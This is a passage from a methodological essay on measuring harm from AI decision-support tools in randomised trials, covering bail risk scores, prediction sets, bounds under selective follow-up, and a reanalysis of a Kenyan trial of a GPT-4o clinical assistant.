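Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid joint outcomes because using them requires stronger assumptions. They judge each decision against a single potential outcome, which is whether the person would commit a crime if released. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is a false negative. Demanding cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime if released is a false positive.

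The official's decision determines which of these outcomes anyone sees. If the official demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after an ordinary release. This is called the selective labels problem, and because of it the trial cannot measure the false positive rate in either arm.

It can still measure the change in that rate. People who would commit no crime if released either get released (a true negative) or face cash bail (a false positive). Randomisation gives both arms the same share of such people, so if true negatives rise by 0.7 points, false positives must fall by 0.7 points. The early counts give:

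| Decision and outcome if released | Scores hidden | Scores shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Released, no new crime (true negative) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail, no new crime (false positive) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 points |
| Cash bail, new crime (true positive) | Unknown | Unknown | +1.1 points |

The two kinds of wrong decision combined fell by 1.7 points, with an interval of roughly −9.0 to +5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in misclassification, using a slightly updated version of the data.

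They then compared the official's unaided decisions with decisions based on the scores alone. No arm of the trial tested the scores alone, so they could only bound the difference, but the bounds were narrow enough to show that using the scores alone would lead to unnecessary cash bail more often. For new crimes, the data favour the unaided official if an unnecessary demand for bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones, was also harsher than the official.

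A hospital could use this method for a tool that advises whether to treat, if the exclusion restriction holds. But the method counts treatment as correct for any patient who would come to harm without it, even if the treatment doesn't help. It also records the same false positive whether an unnecessary drug has no ill effects or kills the patient. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes.

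### Right alone, wrong with the tool

The change in misclassification is also a net figure, because a tool can correct some errors and cause others. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study the errors a tool causes in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Their systems require an expert to choose from a shortlist of possible answers. Counterfactual harm occurs when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist.

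We can measure the harm from a shortlist of answers if we assume counterfactual monotonicity, which means that an expert who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it, with everything else unchanged. Under this assumption, the shortlist can do harm only by leaving out the right answer. The harm rate is then the share of cases in which the unaided expert is right and the shortlist omits the right answer. Researchers can calculate this rate before anyone uses the system.

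Nobody can test this assumption, because it concerns the same expert facing the same case under two conditions at once. Straitouri and colleagues therefore offer a weaker assumption that an experiment can check, which is that experts are right at least as often with the shorter list as with the longer one. This weaker assumption gives only bounds on the harm.

Suppose experts working alone diagnose 800 of 1,000 scans correctly. The shortlist omits the right diagnosis for 50 scans, 30 of which the experts had right. Under the strong assumption, the system harms only those 30 cases, or 3%. Under the weak assumption, it could also spoil correct diagnoses when the right answer is on the list, as long as it corrects at least as many others. The experts were wrong on 180 scans for which the list contains the right answer, so the system can correct at most 180 diagnoses and spoil at most 180. Under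 the weak assumption, it therefore harms between 30 and 210 cases, or 3% to 21%.

Straitouri and colleagues use these results to choose shortlists that keep average harm below a limit set by the user. In data from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm. Most clinical tools let clinicians ignore their advice, so the strong assumption fits them less well. A clinician can abandon the right answer after reading a persuasive explanation, even when she is free to choose it. A wrong diagnosis also doesn't always hurt the patient.

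### Should individual harm or the average decide?

Whether the average hides harmed patients hardly matters in the main example, because the tool raises harm on average and anyone who counts a harm caused at least as heavily as a harm prevented would keep it switched off. It matters when a tool helps on average. Suppose instead that the tool reduced harm among compliers from 9% to 6%, and overall harm from 6.8% to 6.2%. Under the same assumptions, it would prevent harm to between 0.6% and 1.8% of all patients and cause harm to between 0% and 1.2%.

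A hospital that judges this tool by its average effect would switch it on, but one that takes "first, do no harm" literally might hesitate. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) describes a loss function for the second view, in which killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. If the hospital counts each harm caused as up to 1.5 times as bad as a harm prevented, the tool's benefits outweigh its harms for any share of patients harmed within the bounds. If it counts each harm caused as twice as bad, the harms outweigh the benefits once the share harmed exceeds 0.6%, and the trial data are not enough to determine whether it does. Without the exclusion restriction, the data cannot settle the decision for any weight above about 1.1.

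Sarvet and Stensrud point out a drawback of such weights. When the outcome is death, a policy that minimises anything other than deaths will in general let more people die. Nobody will learn which patients the policy spared, so nobody can check whether it worked. They add that doctors may properly choose between two treatments with equal death rates, even though each might kill some patients whom the other would have saved.

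The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil make a similar point with Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, choosing the safer gun saves 14% of all players but kills another 12% who would have lived with the other gun. A player who gives each death caused by that choice twice the weight of each death prevented would pick the more dangerous gun.

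Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same choice looks reasonable at a bail hearing with the same numbers. A judge might refuse to require cash bail if it would prevent the rearrest of 14% of people but cause the rearrest of another 12%. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice if the options are described by both potential outcomes. This answers the charge of incoherence, but a patient who wants to survive is in the same position as the roulette player and has every reason to prefer the lower risk.

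Koch and Imai show that a trial can rank policies exactly under a loss of this kind only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. With just two options, such as showing or hiding the advice, any loss of that form ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss based only on what actually happens. So whenever the trial alone can settle the choice for every possible division of patients, an ordinary loss can produce the same ranking as one that weighs individual harm. The "do no harm" loss is not a sum of this kind, so the policy it favours can depend on where the truth lies within the bounds.

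Evidence from outside the trial can sometimes reveal hidden harm. Suppose that in a hospital with the same kinds of patients, clinicians open the main example's tool only when they want to, and 5.6% of patients come to harm. When the advice is always shown, 6.8% come to harm, so for at least 1.2% of patients, showing it must cause harm that hiding it would have avoided. But the hospital can act on this without a theory of individual harm, because the averages already favour letting clinicians ask for the advice. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, such data raise the lower bound on the share harmed exactly when they also help someone who decides only by averages. In their later *Rejoinder* (2024), a reply to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, they argue that reasoning about individual harm and reasoning about averages lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

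The average effect therefore seems the better guide to deployment, provided that the hospital calculates it separately for each group of patients it can distinguish. Giving extra weight to harm caused also requires deciding which option counts as acting. Before installation, acting means switching the tool on. A year later, when clinicians rely on it, switching it off could be the act that harms patients, and the same principle would then favour keeping it. The range for individual harm is more useful for deciding what to investigate. If a tool with a small average effect could be harming 1.2% of patients and saving 1.8%, the hospital has good reason to review the cases in which the tool changed the decision.

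## How can the bounds be narrowed, and how should they be reported?

In the trial with both selective following and incomplete follow-up, following the tool changes harm among always-observed compliers by between −5.89 and +2.69 percentage points. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the 304 harms among observed followers happened to the 300 extra patients, whom the trial observes only because their clinicians followed the advice. If r is the fraction of the 300 who came to harm, then:

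Effect = (304 − 300r) / 3,500 − 6.0% = 2.69 − 8.57r points

To narrow the range, the trial team has to learn something about r from other data, assume something about it, or run the trial so that there are fewer extra patients.

### Using baseline data

Suppose the team recorded each patient's risk before randomisation. Subtracting the never-takers within each risk group gives:

| Risk group | Observed followers, advice shown | Harms among them | Observed compliers, advice hidden |
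|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 10 | 700 |
| Higher | 2,800 | 294 | 2,800 |
| All | 3,800 | 304 | 3,500 |

All 300 extra patients are in the low-risk group, which had only 10 harms, so the always-observed compliers had at least 294 of the 304 harms. The lower bound rises to 294 / 3,500 − 6.0% = +2.40 points, while the upper bound stays at +2.69. Apart from sampling error, the data now show that following the tool causes harm.

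The gain depends on where the extra patients are:

| Risk group of the 300 extra patients | Bounds |
|---|---|
| All low | +2.40 to +2.69 points |
| 150 in each group | −1.89 to +2.69 points |
| All higher | −5.71 to +2.69 points |

When harm is rare, splitting patients into groups raises the lower bound only if the extra patients outnumber the harms in some groups but not in others. Splitting does not change the upper bound, because it is always possible that none of the extra patients came to harm.

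The baseline traits that narrow the bounds most are those that predict whose outcome the trial will observe. In simulations by Kennedy and colleagues, the bounds were on average 91 points wide without such traits, 58 points with two traits moderately correlated with selection into the sample (about 0.50), and 6 points with two strongly correlated ones (about 0.85). If baseline traits predict selection perfectly, the bounds shrink to a single value. Kennedy and colleagues suggest looking for such traits in pilot data. In decision support, the tool's own risk score is an obvious candidate, provided the software calculates it in both arms from information entered before any advice could appear.

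Jonzon and colleagues prove that averaging valid bounds across groups always gives valid bounds, but not always the narrowest ones. Suppose the lower bound on the effect is −100 percentage points in one half of the patients and 0 in the other, which averages to −50. If the analyst also assumes that the effect is the same in both halves, it must be at least 0 in both, so the overall lower bound rises to 0. That assumption would be hard to defend for harm, because a tool can hardly add 3 percentage points of harm in a group where only 1% of patients are ever harmed.

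Using many small groups can make the bounds look narrower than they should be. Suppose two clinics each truly have 10 extra patients and 10 harms, so the always-observed patients may have had no harms. By chance, the trial data give estimates of 15 extra patients at one clinic and 5 at the other. The calculated minimum number of harms among always-observed patients is then 0 at the first clinic and 5 at the second, for a total of 5 instead of 0. The errors do not cancel because a clinic's minimum cannot be negative. Across hundreds of clinics, they can make the bounds much too narrow.

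*Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* finds in simulations that trimming within many small groups gives noisy and sometimes badly centred bounds. A single patient can change a group's result, and some groups have too few patients for the calculation. The paper proposes reweighting patients to allow for different assignment rates, then trimming one common share from the pooled sample. The resulting bounds are more stable but can be wider, because pooling discards some information within groups. For most trials of decision support, trimming within a few risk groups chosen in advance seems a sensible compromise.

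### How sick are the extra patients?

Without useful baseline data, an analyst can instead use a dominance assumption, which only ranks the groups by risk. Assuming that the extra patients were at least as sick as the always-observed compliers lowers the upper bound to +2.00 points, and assuming that they were no sicker raises the lower bound to +2.00 points. The trial data fit both assumptions equally well, so whether the tool appears harmful depends on a clinical judgement about which group was sicker.

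A limit on how much the risks differ is easier to discuss with clinicians than a ranking alone. Suppose the extra patients came to harm at most k times as often as the always-observed compliers. The compliers' harm rate with the advice is then at least 304 / (3,500 + 300k). If k is 2, this is 7.4%, and the effect is at least +1.41 percentage points. The lower bound stays above zero until k reaches about 5.2.

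Baseline traits can make one judgement more plausible than another. Suppose 1,140 of the 3,800 observed followers are over 75 (30%), compared with 945 of the 3,500 observed compliers in the control arm (27%). The difference of 195 must come from the 300 extra patients, so 65% of them are over 75. That would favour the view that they are sicker, but it would not prove it, because older patients who return for a check-up may be unusually fit for their age.

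### What point estimates cost

Stronger assumptions give a single estimate instead of bounds. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches, which are weighting under principal ignorability and mixture models.

Principal ignorability is the assumption that patients with the same recorded baseline traits have the same expected outcome, whatever their stratum. In the example, an extra patient would then have the same risk as an always-observed complier in the same risk group. Among observed followers, 70% of the low-risk group and all of the higher-risk group are always-observed. Weighting the harms by these shares gives 0.7 × 10 + 294 = 301 harms among 3,500 patients, or 8.6%, and an effect of +2.60 points.

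If the analyst ignored the risk groups, the same method would give +2.00 points. The estimate therefore depends on which traits the analyst includes, and its confidence interval does not reflect that choice. The assumption also fits AI advice poorly. Patients may return because they feel ill, and clinicians may follow or reject the tool because of something they noticed but did not record.

A mixture model treats the observed followers as a mix of strata and estimates each stratum's size and outcomes together. A Bayesian version starts with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible value before the analyst sees the data. In *Bayesian inference for cluster-randomized trials with multivariate outcomes*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) develop a Bayesian mixture model for trials in which some patients die and others drop out, and apply it to quality of life in a trial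 of telecare.

Their model assumes that the treatment never causes a death. It also assumes that, among patients with the same baseline traits, whether survival data are missing is unrelated to survival or quality of life, and whether a survivor's score is missing is unrelated to the score itself. A tool that prompts sick patients to return could easily violate the last assumption. The model can use two outcomes at once, such as physical and mental health, which may help separate the strata.

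Yes-or-no outcomes give a mixture model much less information for separating two groups of patients. Wages or quality-of-life scores may form two visible clusters, but combining two groups with different harm rates produces only one overall harm rate. The 304 harms could come from 3,500 patients at 8.6% and 300 at 1%, or from 3,500 at 6.0% and 300 at 31%. Without informative baseline traits, the choice between these splits depends on the prior.

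Suppose the prior makes every harm rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible in each group, independently of the other. With unlimited patients in the same proportions, the average estimate would be −1.6 points, with a 95% interval of −5.7 to +2.5. A prior that constrains the two groups to similar rates would give about +2.0 points from the same data, so the estimate would suggest harm instead of benefit.

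Zhou and colleagues aim to help researchers decide whether to use principal strata, without taking a side in the wider dispute over them. Kennedy and colleagues considered several assumptions that would give a point estimate in their intensive care study and judged them probably implausible. A point estimate can still be useful when reported alongside the bounds that hold without its extra assumptions.

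### Designing the trial to lose fewer outcomes

Better data can narrow the bounds without adding assumptions. Trial teams already need to run the tool in the control arm, with its output hidden from clinicians, to measure agreement. Doing so also shows which control patients would have received advice, so analysts can leave out patients for whom the tool had nothing to recommend. If the haematologist in the CLOT trial at Vanderbilt had also reviewed the control children and kept the recommendations hidden, the analysts could have compared only the children in each arm who had a recommendation.

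The team should also fix the list of eligible patients before randomisation, so that clinicians cannot choose whom to enrol once they know their assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends collecting baseline data before randomisation, because data collected afterwards can introduce bias.

Linking patients to death registers and hospital records can provide outcomes for people who never return to the clinic. Suppose this raised the number of observed compliers to 3,900 with the advice hidden and 3,930 with it shown. There would be only 30 extra observed compliers with the advice shown, and the bounds would be about 0.8 percentage points apart instead of 8.6. The team should use the linked records for every patient, not just for those who missed their visit, so that harm is defined the same way for everyone. Death is the most reliable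 outcome to link. Admission is less reliable because the advice may lead a clinician to admit a patient who would otherwise have recovered at home.

For outcomes that no register holds, the team can choose a random sample of the lost patients and put all its effort into finding them. Statisticians call this double sampling. In the combined example, 800 outcomes are missing with the advice shown and 1,100 with it hidden. Suppose the team picks a fifth of these patients at random and finds them all:

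| | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Harms already recorded | 574 | 480 |
| Patients with missing outcomes | 800 | 1,100 |
| Patients traced | 160 | 220 |
| Harms among those traced | 16 (10%) | 33 (15%) |
| Estimated harms among all missing patients | 80 | 165 |
| Estimated total harms | 654 | 645 |

The harm rates are now 6.54% and 6.45%, a difference of 0.09 points. Dividing by the complier share of 40% gives an effect of about +0.2 points among all compliers, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.0 to +2.4. Tracing 380 people has replaced the bounds with a point estimate, which also covers a broader group of patients. If the team failed to find a tenth of the sample, the worst-case bounds on the effect of showing the advice would be about 2 points apart, compared with 19 points without tracing. Double sampling cannot help when a patient died before the outcome could occur, because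 that patient has no outcome to record.

### Sampling error and the width of the bounds

In a real trial, each bound is an estimate with its own standard error, so the report needs a confidence interval around the bounds. A larger trial reduces the sampling error but not the distance between the bounds.

In 2004, Imbens and Manski derived a confidence interval that covers the true effect with a chosen probability, usually 95%. A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. When the bounds are far apart, the true effect can be close to only one of them, so sampling error can exclude it on only one side. That side can then have the whole 5% chance of error, so the interval extends just 1.645 standard errors beyond each bound. As the bounds move closer together, the multiplier rises towards 1.96. An analyst who wants to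 cover the whole range between the bounds, not just the true effect, should use 1.96 throughout.

The earlier trial with incomplete follow-up, in which clinicians' responses played no part, gives:

| Patients per arm | Bounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −4.17 to +1.39 points | −5.06 to +2.00 points |
| 1,000,000 | −4.17 to +1.39 points | −4.26 to +1.45 points |

A hundred times as many patients removes most of the sampling error but leaves a range of 5.6 points.

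The number of patients to trim is also an estimate. In the combined example, the estimate of 300 extra patients has a standard error of about 41. This error affects the lower bound of +2.40, which assumes that none of the extra patients are in the higher-risk group. The bound falls by one point for every 35 who are. Semenova allows for this kind of error in the Oregon insurance data by drawing 1,000 new samples from the original data and repeating both the trimming and the regression in each.

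Standard errors can also fail when a bound is close to a point where its formula changes. The lower bound of −5.89 comes from a trial in which the number of harms, 304, is just above the number of extra patients, 300. With fewer than 300 harms, the formula would change, because the always-observed compliers cannot have fewer than zero harms. The usual standard errors require a smooth formula, and Kennedy and colleagues have to assume that almost no group of patients is exactly at the point where the formula changes.

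Some bounds exclude zero even after allowing for sampling error. In one task of *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, the intervention lowered the average score by 4.96 points. After trimming 23.7% of the control group, the bounds were −7.01 and −3.34, with confidence intervals reaching from −8.70 to −1.62. The conclusion that scores fell therefore holds despite sampling error and unsubmitted documents, provided that the intervention never made any participant more likely to submit one.

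### Clustering by clinician

The confidence interval must also allow for the similarity between patients of the same clinician. Tong and colleagues warn that ignoring such clustering leads to too many false positives in cluster-randomised trials.

Suppose the combined example had randomised 200 clinicians with 100 patients each, and the correlation between patients of the same clinician was 0.02. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so standard errors grow by a factor of 1.73. If the extra patients were no more likely to be harmed than the others, the results would be:

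| Analysis | Bounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring clinicians | +2.00 to +2.69 points | +0.5 to +4.2 points |
| Allowing for clinicians | +2.00 to +2.69 points | −0.7 to +5.5 points |

Clustering leaves the bounds unchanged, but the trial can no longer exclude a small benefit.

Randomising within matched pairs or blocks makes the usual formula overstate the standard error. In simulations for *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, the formula gave an average standard error of 0.057, against a true value of 0.040. Its 95% intervals were wider than necessary, covering the right value about 99.5% of the time. The analysis should therefore match the way the trial assigned patients.

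When some clinicians or clinics have more patients than others, the report should also state whether it averages over patients or over clusters. Suppose a tool raises harm by 1 point at a clinic with 900 always-observed patients and by 5 points at one with 100. The average increase is 1.4 points over patients but 3 points over clinics. Tong and colleagues define both effects for always-survivors. The average over patients is usually the more natural measure of harm.

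### What the existing guidance asks for

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), sets out the ICH framework for defining treatment effects. The American drug regulator issued the same guidance as FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It asks researchers to define the estimand, the exact effect they want to know, before choosing a method to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues list five attributes of an estimand, which for the combined example would be:

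| Attribute | Combined example |
|---|---|
| Population | Patients eligible for the tool's advice |
| Treatment | Access to the advice, compared with no access |
| Endpoint | Any specified harm within a fixed time |
| Summary | Difference in the percentage of patients harmed |
| Strategy for events after randomisation | Principal stratum: compliers whose outcome would be observed in either arm |

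Intercurrent events are events after randomisation that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. They include deaths and, in these trials, a clinician's decision to ignore the advice. Under the treatment policy strategy, the analysis counts harms whether or not clinicians followed the tool, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. According to a summary by ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, the guidance also requires protocols to specify the main estimands, a primary estimator for each and at least one planned sensitivity analysis.

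E9(R1) prompts a trial team to decide whose harm to measure and how to treat deaths, but it contains no instruction to report bounds when the data are consistent with more than one answer. Its usual cases concern patients who stop or switch treatment, so a team testing decision support must define clinician adherence itself.

CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for trial reports, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. These items help readers judge whether the tool ran in the same way in both arms. However, they do not require reports to state how often clinicians' decisions matched the tool's advice when that advice was hidden, which readers need to estimate the complier share.

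*Principles and Guidelines*, from May 2026, contains 33 guidelines for randomised evaluations of AI, mainly those that measure human performance. Several apply directly to patient harm:

- **Adherence:** Log actual use, define compliance in advance and check whether it differs between arms. The intention-to-treat effect is the primary result, with the effect among compliers as a sensitivity check.
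- **Harm:** Collect harm data in the same way in both arms, report all harms, and treat a difference in drop-out as a possible sign of harm.
- **Missing data:** Monitor losses by arm during the trial, set thresholds for action in advance and test how the results depend on the handling of missing outcomes.

Calling the complier effect a sensitivity check is confusing. A sensitivity analysis tests whether an answer holds under different assumptions, but the complier effect is the answer to a different question, as the document's own glossary states. The glossary also describes compliers as the people who used the AI, which is right only if nobody in the control arm can use it. When D means agreement, most clinicians who agree with the tool may be always-takers.

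The guidelines do not mention bounds. They call for sensitivity analyses of missing data but contain no instructions for reporting a result when plausible analyses give estimates with opposite signs.

### A reporting order

A trial report can fill these gaps by starting with what randomisation supports on its own and then adding one assumption at a time.

In the combined example, staff recorded harm in 5.74% of patients assigned to the advice arm and 4.80% of the rest. The intention-to-treat effect on recorded harm is therefore 0.94 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 1.56 if the trial randomised patients individually. Recorded harm can rise simply because more patients return. If the missing outcomes exist, the effect on actual harm across all patients is between −10.06 and +8.94 points, before allowing for sampling error.

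**2. Counts by arm.** The report should give the number of patients, observed outcomes and harms in each arm, separately for decisions that agreed with the tool and those that did not. It should also separate deaths from other missing outcomes. Readers can then repeat the subtraction and trimming themselves.

**3. Bounds, from the weakest assumptions to the strongest.** Each row should refer to the same patients, so that a narrower range cannot come from a change of population. For always-observed compliers, all the rows below assume that ignored advice affects neither harm nor follow-up:

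| Further assumption | Effect on harm |
|---|---|
| None | −6.36 to +8.91 points |
| Following the advice never causes a patient to go missing | −5.89 to +2.69 points |
| Also, extra patients are at most five times as likely to be harmed as always-observed compliers | +0.08 to +2.69 points |
| At most twice as likely | +1.41 to +2.69 points |
| No more likely | +2.00 to +2.69 points |
| Equally likely | +2.00 points |

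Each row also needs a confidence interval that allows for clustering. The protocol should name the main row so that the team can't choose an assumption after seeing which result it gives. Readers should not mistake the bounds for the range of effects on individual patients. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (Lee, 2026) calculates separate ranges for individuals in the Job Corps data, and most include both wage gains and wage losses.

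**4. The team should report what violation would change its conclusion.** Suppose the team assumes that the extra patients were no more likely to be harmed than the others, and concludes that following the tool raised harm by at least 2.00 points. It should report that this lower bound would fall to zero, removing the evidence of harm, if about 31% of the 300 extra patients came to harm, roughly five times the rate among always-observed compliers. It should add that the bound would also fall to zero if merely seeing the advice raised harm by 1.3 points among the observed patients whose clinicians ignored it.

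## What do the bounds show in the Kenyan trial of a language-model assistant?

Between April and July 2025, researchers tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private company whose patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As an officer types notes, the tool sends them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have long surpassed. The tool then shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical concern. The officer can accept, adapt or ignore the advice.

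Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report randomising 103 officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

| Arm | Patients analysed | Treatment failures | Failure rate |
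|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown | 4,693 | 102 | 2.17% |
| No advice | 4,654 | 94 | 2.02% |

Harm was slightly more common in the arm with the tool, by a raw difference of 0.15 percentage points, and that arm had eight more failures. The main published result is in the opposite direction, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). This corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool (between 13 fewer and 1 more). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) described the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

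### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The most likely explanation is that the split of patients between the two arms differed widely from clinic to clinic. Kawangware had 329 patients in the arm with the tool and 24 in the control arm, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not mention balancing the arms within each clinic.

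At seven clinics, patients with the tool outnumbered control patients by more than 100. Those clinics supplied 65% of all patients with the tool but only 27% of the controls. If failures were more common there for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The table illustrates this with patient numbers and totals from the trial, but the split of failures between the two groups of clinics is invented, because the paper does not give failures by clinic.

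| Clinics | Failures, no advice | Failures, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| The seven with many more tool patients | 45 of 1,273 (3.5%) | 84 of 3,046 (2.8%) |
| The other nine | 49 of 3,381 (1.4%) | 18 of 1,647 (1.1%) |
| All | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |

The tool lowers the odds of failure by about a quarter in each group of clinics, but the odds rise slightly when the groups are combined. The gap between the clinics does not have to be extreme to produce this reversal. It could arise because some clinics see sicker patients or because patients who live nearby come back more readily.

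The published analysis allows the underlying failure rate to differ between clinics and between officers, so it relies mostly on comparisons within clinics. That makes it a better guide to the tool's effect than the raw counts. But there were only 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers, or about 12 per clinic and two per officer, so the result still depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. The analysis also weights busy officers differently from the raw totals, which may explain part of the reversal.

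Penda had used a better-balanced design only months before, when it rolled out the same tool. It randomised officers within each clinic because the clinics serve different populations (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

### Who left the sample

Research assistants obtained patients' consent before the consultation, so the advice in that visit could not affect who agreed to take part. Of the 10,591 patients who consented, the trial team excluded 889 before comparing the arms. In 570 cases an officer who had not consented to the trial was involved, in 306 the patient saw officers from both arms, and in 13 the team could not find the medical record. The remaining 9,702 patients divide as follows:

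| | Advice shown | No advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen | 4,888 | 4,814 |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 |
| Withdrew | 4 | 7 |
| Saw several officers from the same arm | 130 | 124 |
| Analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |

Follow-up was unusually thorough. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and called again every day if nobody answered. But the arm with the tool still lost about twice as many patients as the control arm. Counting withdrawals, 1.37% of its outcomes are missing, compared with 0.77% in the control arm. Chance would rarely produce that gap if patients were independent of one another. The tool seems unlikely to have caused it, because neither the patients nor the callers knew who had been in which arm. Patients at some clinics may be harder to reach by phone. If so, the clinic imbalance would explain this difference too.

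The analysis left out the 254 patients who saw several officers. Agweyu and colleagues say in their results that these visits risked confusion about the patient's arm, but according to their flow diagram, all the officers in each visit came from the same arm. If so, the arm is known, and an intention-to-treat analysis could have kept these patients. Excluding them may also introduce bias, because a red alert could prompt an officer to call in a colleague.

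The paper is also inconsistent about the 306 mixed-arm visits. Under the methods section, such visits stay in the intention-to-treat analysis, but the flow diagram shows them as excluded. Neither arm's bounds can include them, because the patients saw officers from both arms.

### Bounds from the published counts

Agweyu and colleagues analysed only patients with a recorded outcome and did not calculate bounds. Applying the worst-case and trimming methods to their counts gives:

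| Patients treated as missing | Method | Effect on treatment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or withdrawn (65 and 36) | Worst case | −0.63 to +1.51 points |
| Also those who saw several officers (195 and 160) | Worst case | −3.19 to +4.12 points |
| Lost or withdrawn (65 and 36) | Trimming | +0.14 to +0.75 points |

The top of the first range is the result if treatment failed for all 65 missing patients in the tool group and none of the 36 missing controls, which gives failure rates of 167 of 4,758 (3.51%) with the tool and 94 of 4,690 (2.00%) without it. The bottom is the result if treatment failed for none of the 65 and all of the 36, which gives rates of 102 of 4,758 (2.14%) and 130 of 4,690 (2.77%).

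The second range is about three and a half times as wide as the first, although the extra patients are only 2.6% of the sample. It is probably far too pessimistic, since research assistants may well have reached many of the patients who saw several officers. Adding those patients' outcomes to the analysis would remove most of the extra width.

The trimming bounds cover only patients who would be followed up in either arm. Because follow-up was more complete in the control arm, the bounds rely on the assumption that showing the advice can cause loss to follow-up but never prevent it. Under that assumption, about 28 of the 4,654 observed controls would have been lost if the advice had been shown, so the analysis excludes that number. The effect on treatment failure is +0.14 percentage points if none of those 28 failed treatment and +0.75 if all of them did.

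These figures do not prove that the tool causes harm, even though both are above zero. Sampling error alone widens the range to roughly −0.35 to +1.35 points, and accounting for the similarity between patients of the same officer would widen it further.

The bounds also use the raw counts, so they are not adjusted for the clinic imbalance. The published adjustment moved the estimated effect from +0.15 to about −0.5 points. If it moved the bounds by the same amount, the trimming bounds would be about −0.5 to +0.1 points, and the narrower worst-case range would be −1.3 to +0.9. This correction is rough, and a proper one would calculate the bounds within each clinic, which requires counts of failures and losses at each clinic.

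Under less extreme assumptions, the missing outcomes have little effect on the main result. If 20% of the lost and withdrawn patients in each arm had failed treatment, about ten times the usual rate, the raw difference would rise only from +0.15 to +0.26 points. The small number of failures and the uneven clinics are bigger problems.

Poor follow-up would have made the bounds wider, as the earlier rollout shows. Korom and colleagues report that 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool did not feel better after eight days, compared with 4.3% of the others. But about 61% of patients in each group had no follow-up result, so the worst-case bounds on that effect run from about −62 to +61 percentage points.

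Even the trial's 101 missing patients are too many to bound the tool's effect on rarer harms tightly. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 controls died or went into hospital, about 0.3% of patients. The worst-case bounds on the tool's effect on this outcome are −0.84 to +1.30 percentage points. Trimming narrows them to −0.07 to +0.30, again before allowing for sampling error or clustering by clinic.

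### Why the adherence figures do not give the complier share

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 91.8% of the outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged what the officers did:

| Officer's response to the red alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 19.5% |
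| Followed it partly | 573 | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 23.2% |

The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Officers rejected the advice in only 232 cases and followed it fully in only 195, so they followed it partly in at least 289 of the unjustified cases. Presumably the panel thought the officer should have done more in many of those cases.

The panel's figures for following red alerts, 19.5% or 76.8% if partial following counts, do not give the share of compliers because they do not measure how often the advice changed the decision. Their denominator is also red alerts, not patients. Agweyu and colleagues do not give the total number of red alerts, so we cannot tell how many of the 4,693 patients had one. The figures also leave out yellow advice, which could change decisions too.

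The larger problem is the control arm, where the trial team disabled the tool. Agweyu and colleagues do not report which alerts it would have produced there, so we do not know how often officers made the recommended changes unprompted. They probably did so sometimes, because the tool checks notes while the officer is still writing them, and a red alert may concern something she was about to do anyway.

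The 2025 rollout provides evidence of this, because the software also ran unseen for officers without access. In 45–50% of their visits, the first check in at least one category was red, and about 40% of visits still had a red result at the end. Some problems therefore disappeared although nobody saw an alert. In the trial's figures, officers like these would have appeared to follow the advice.

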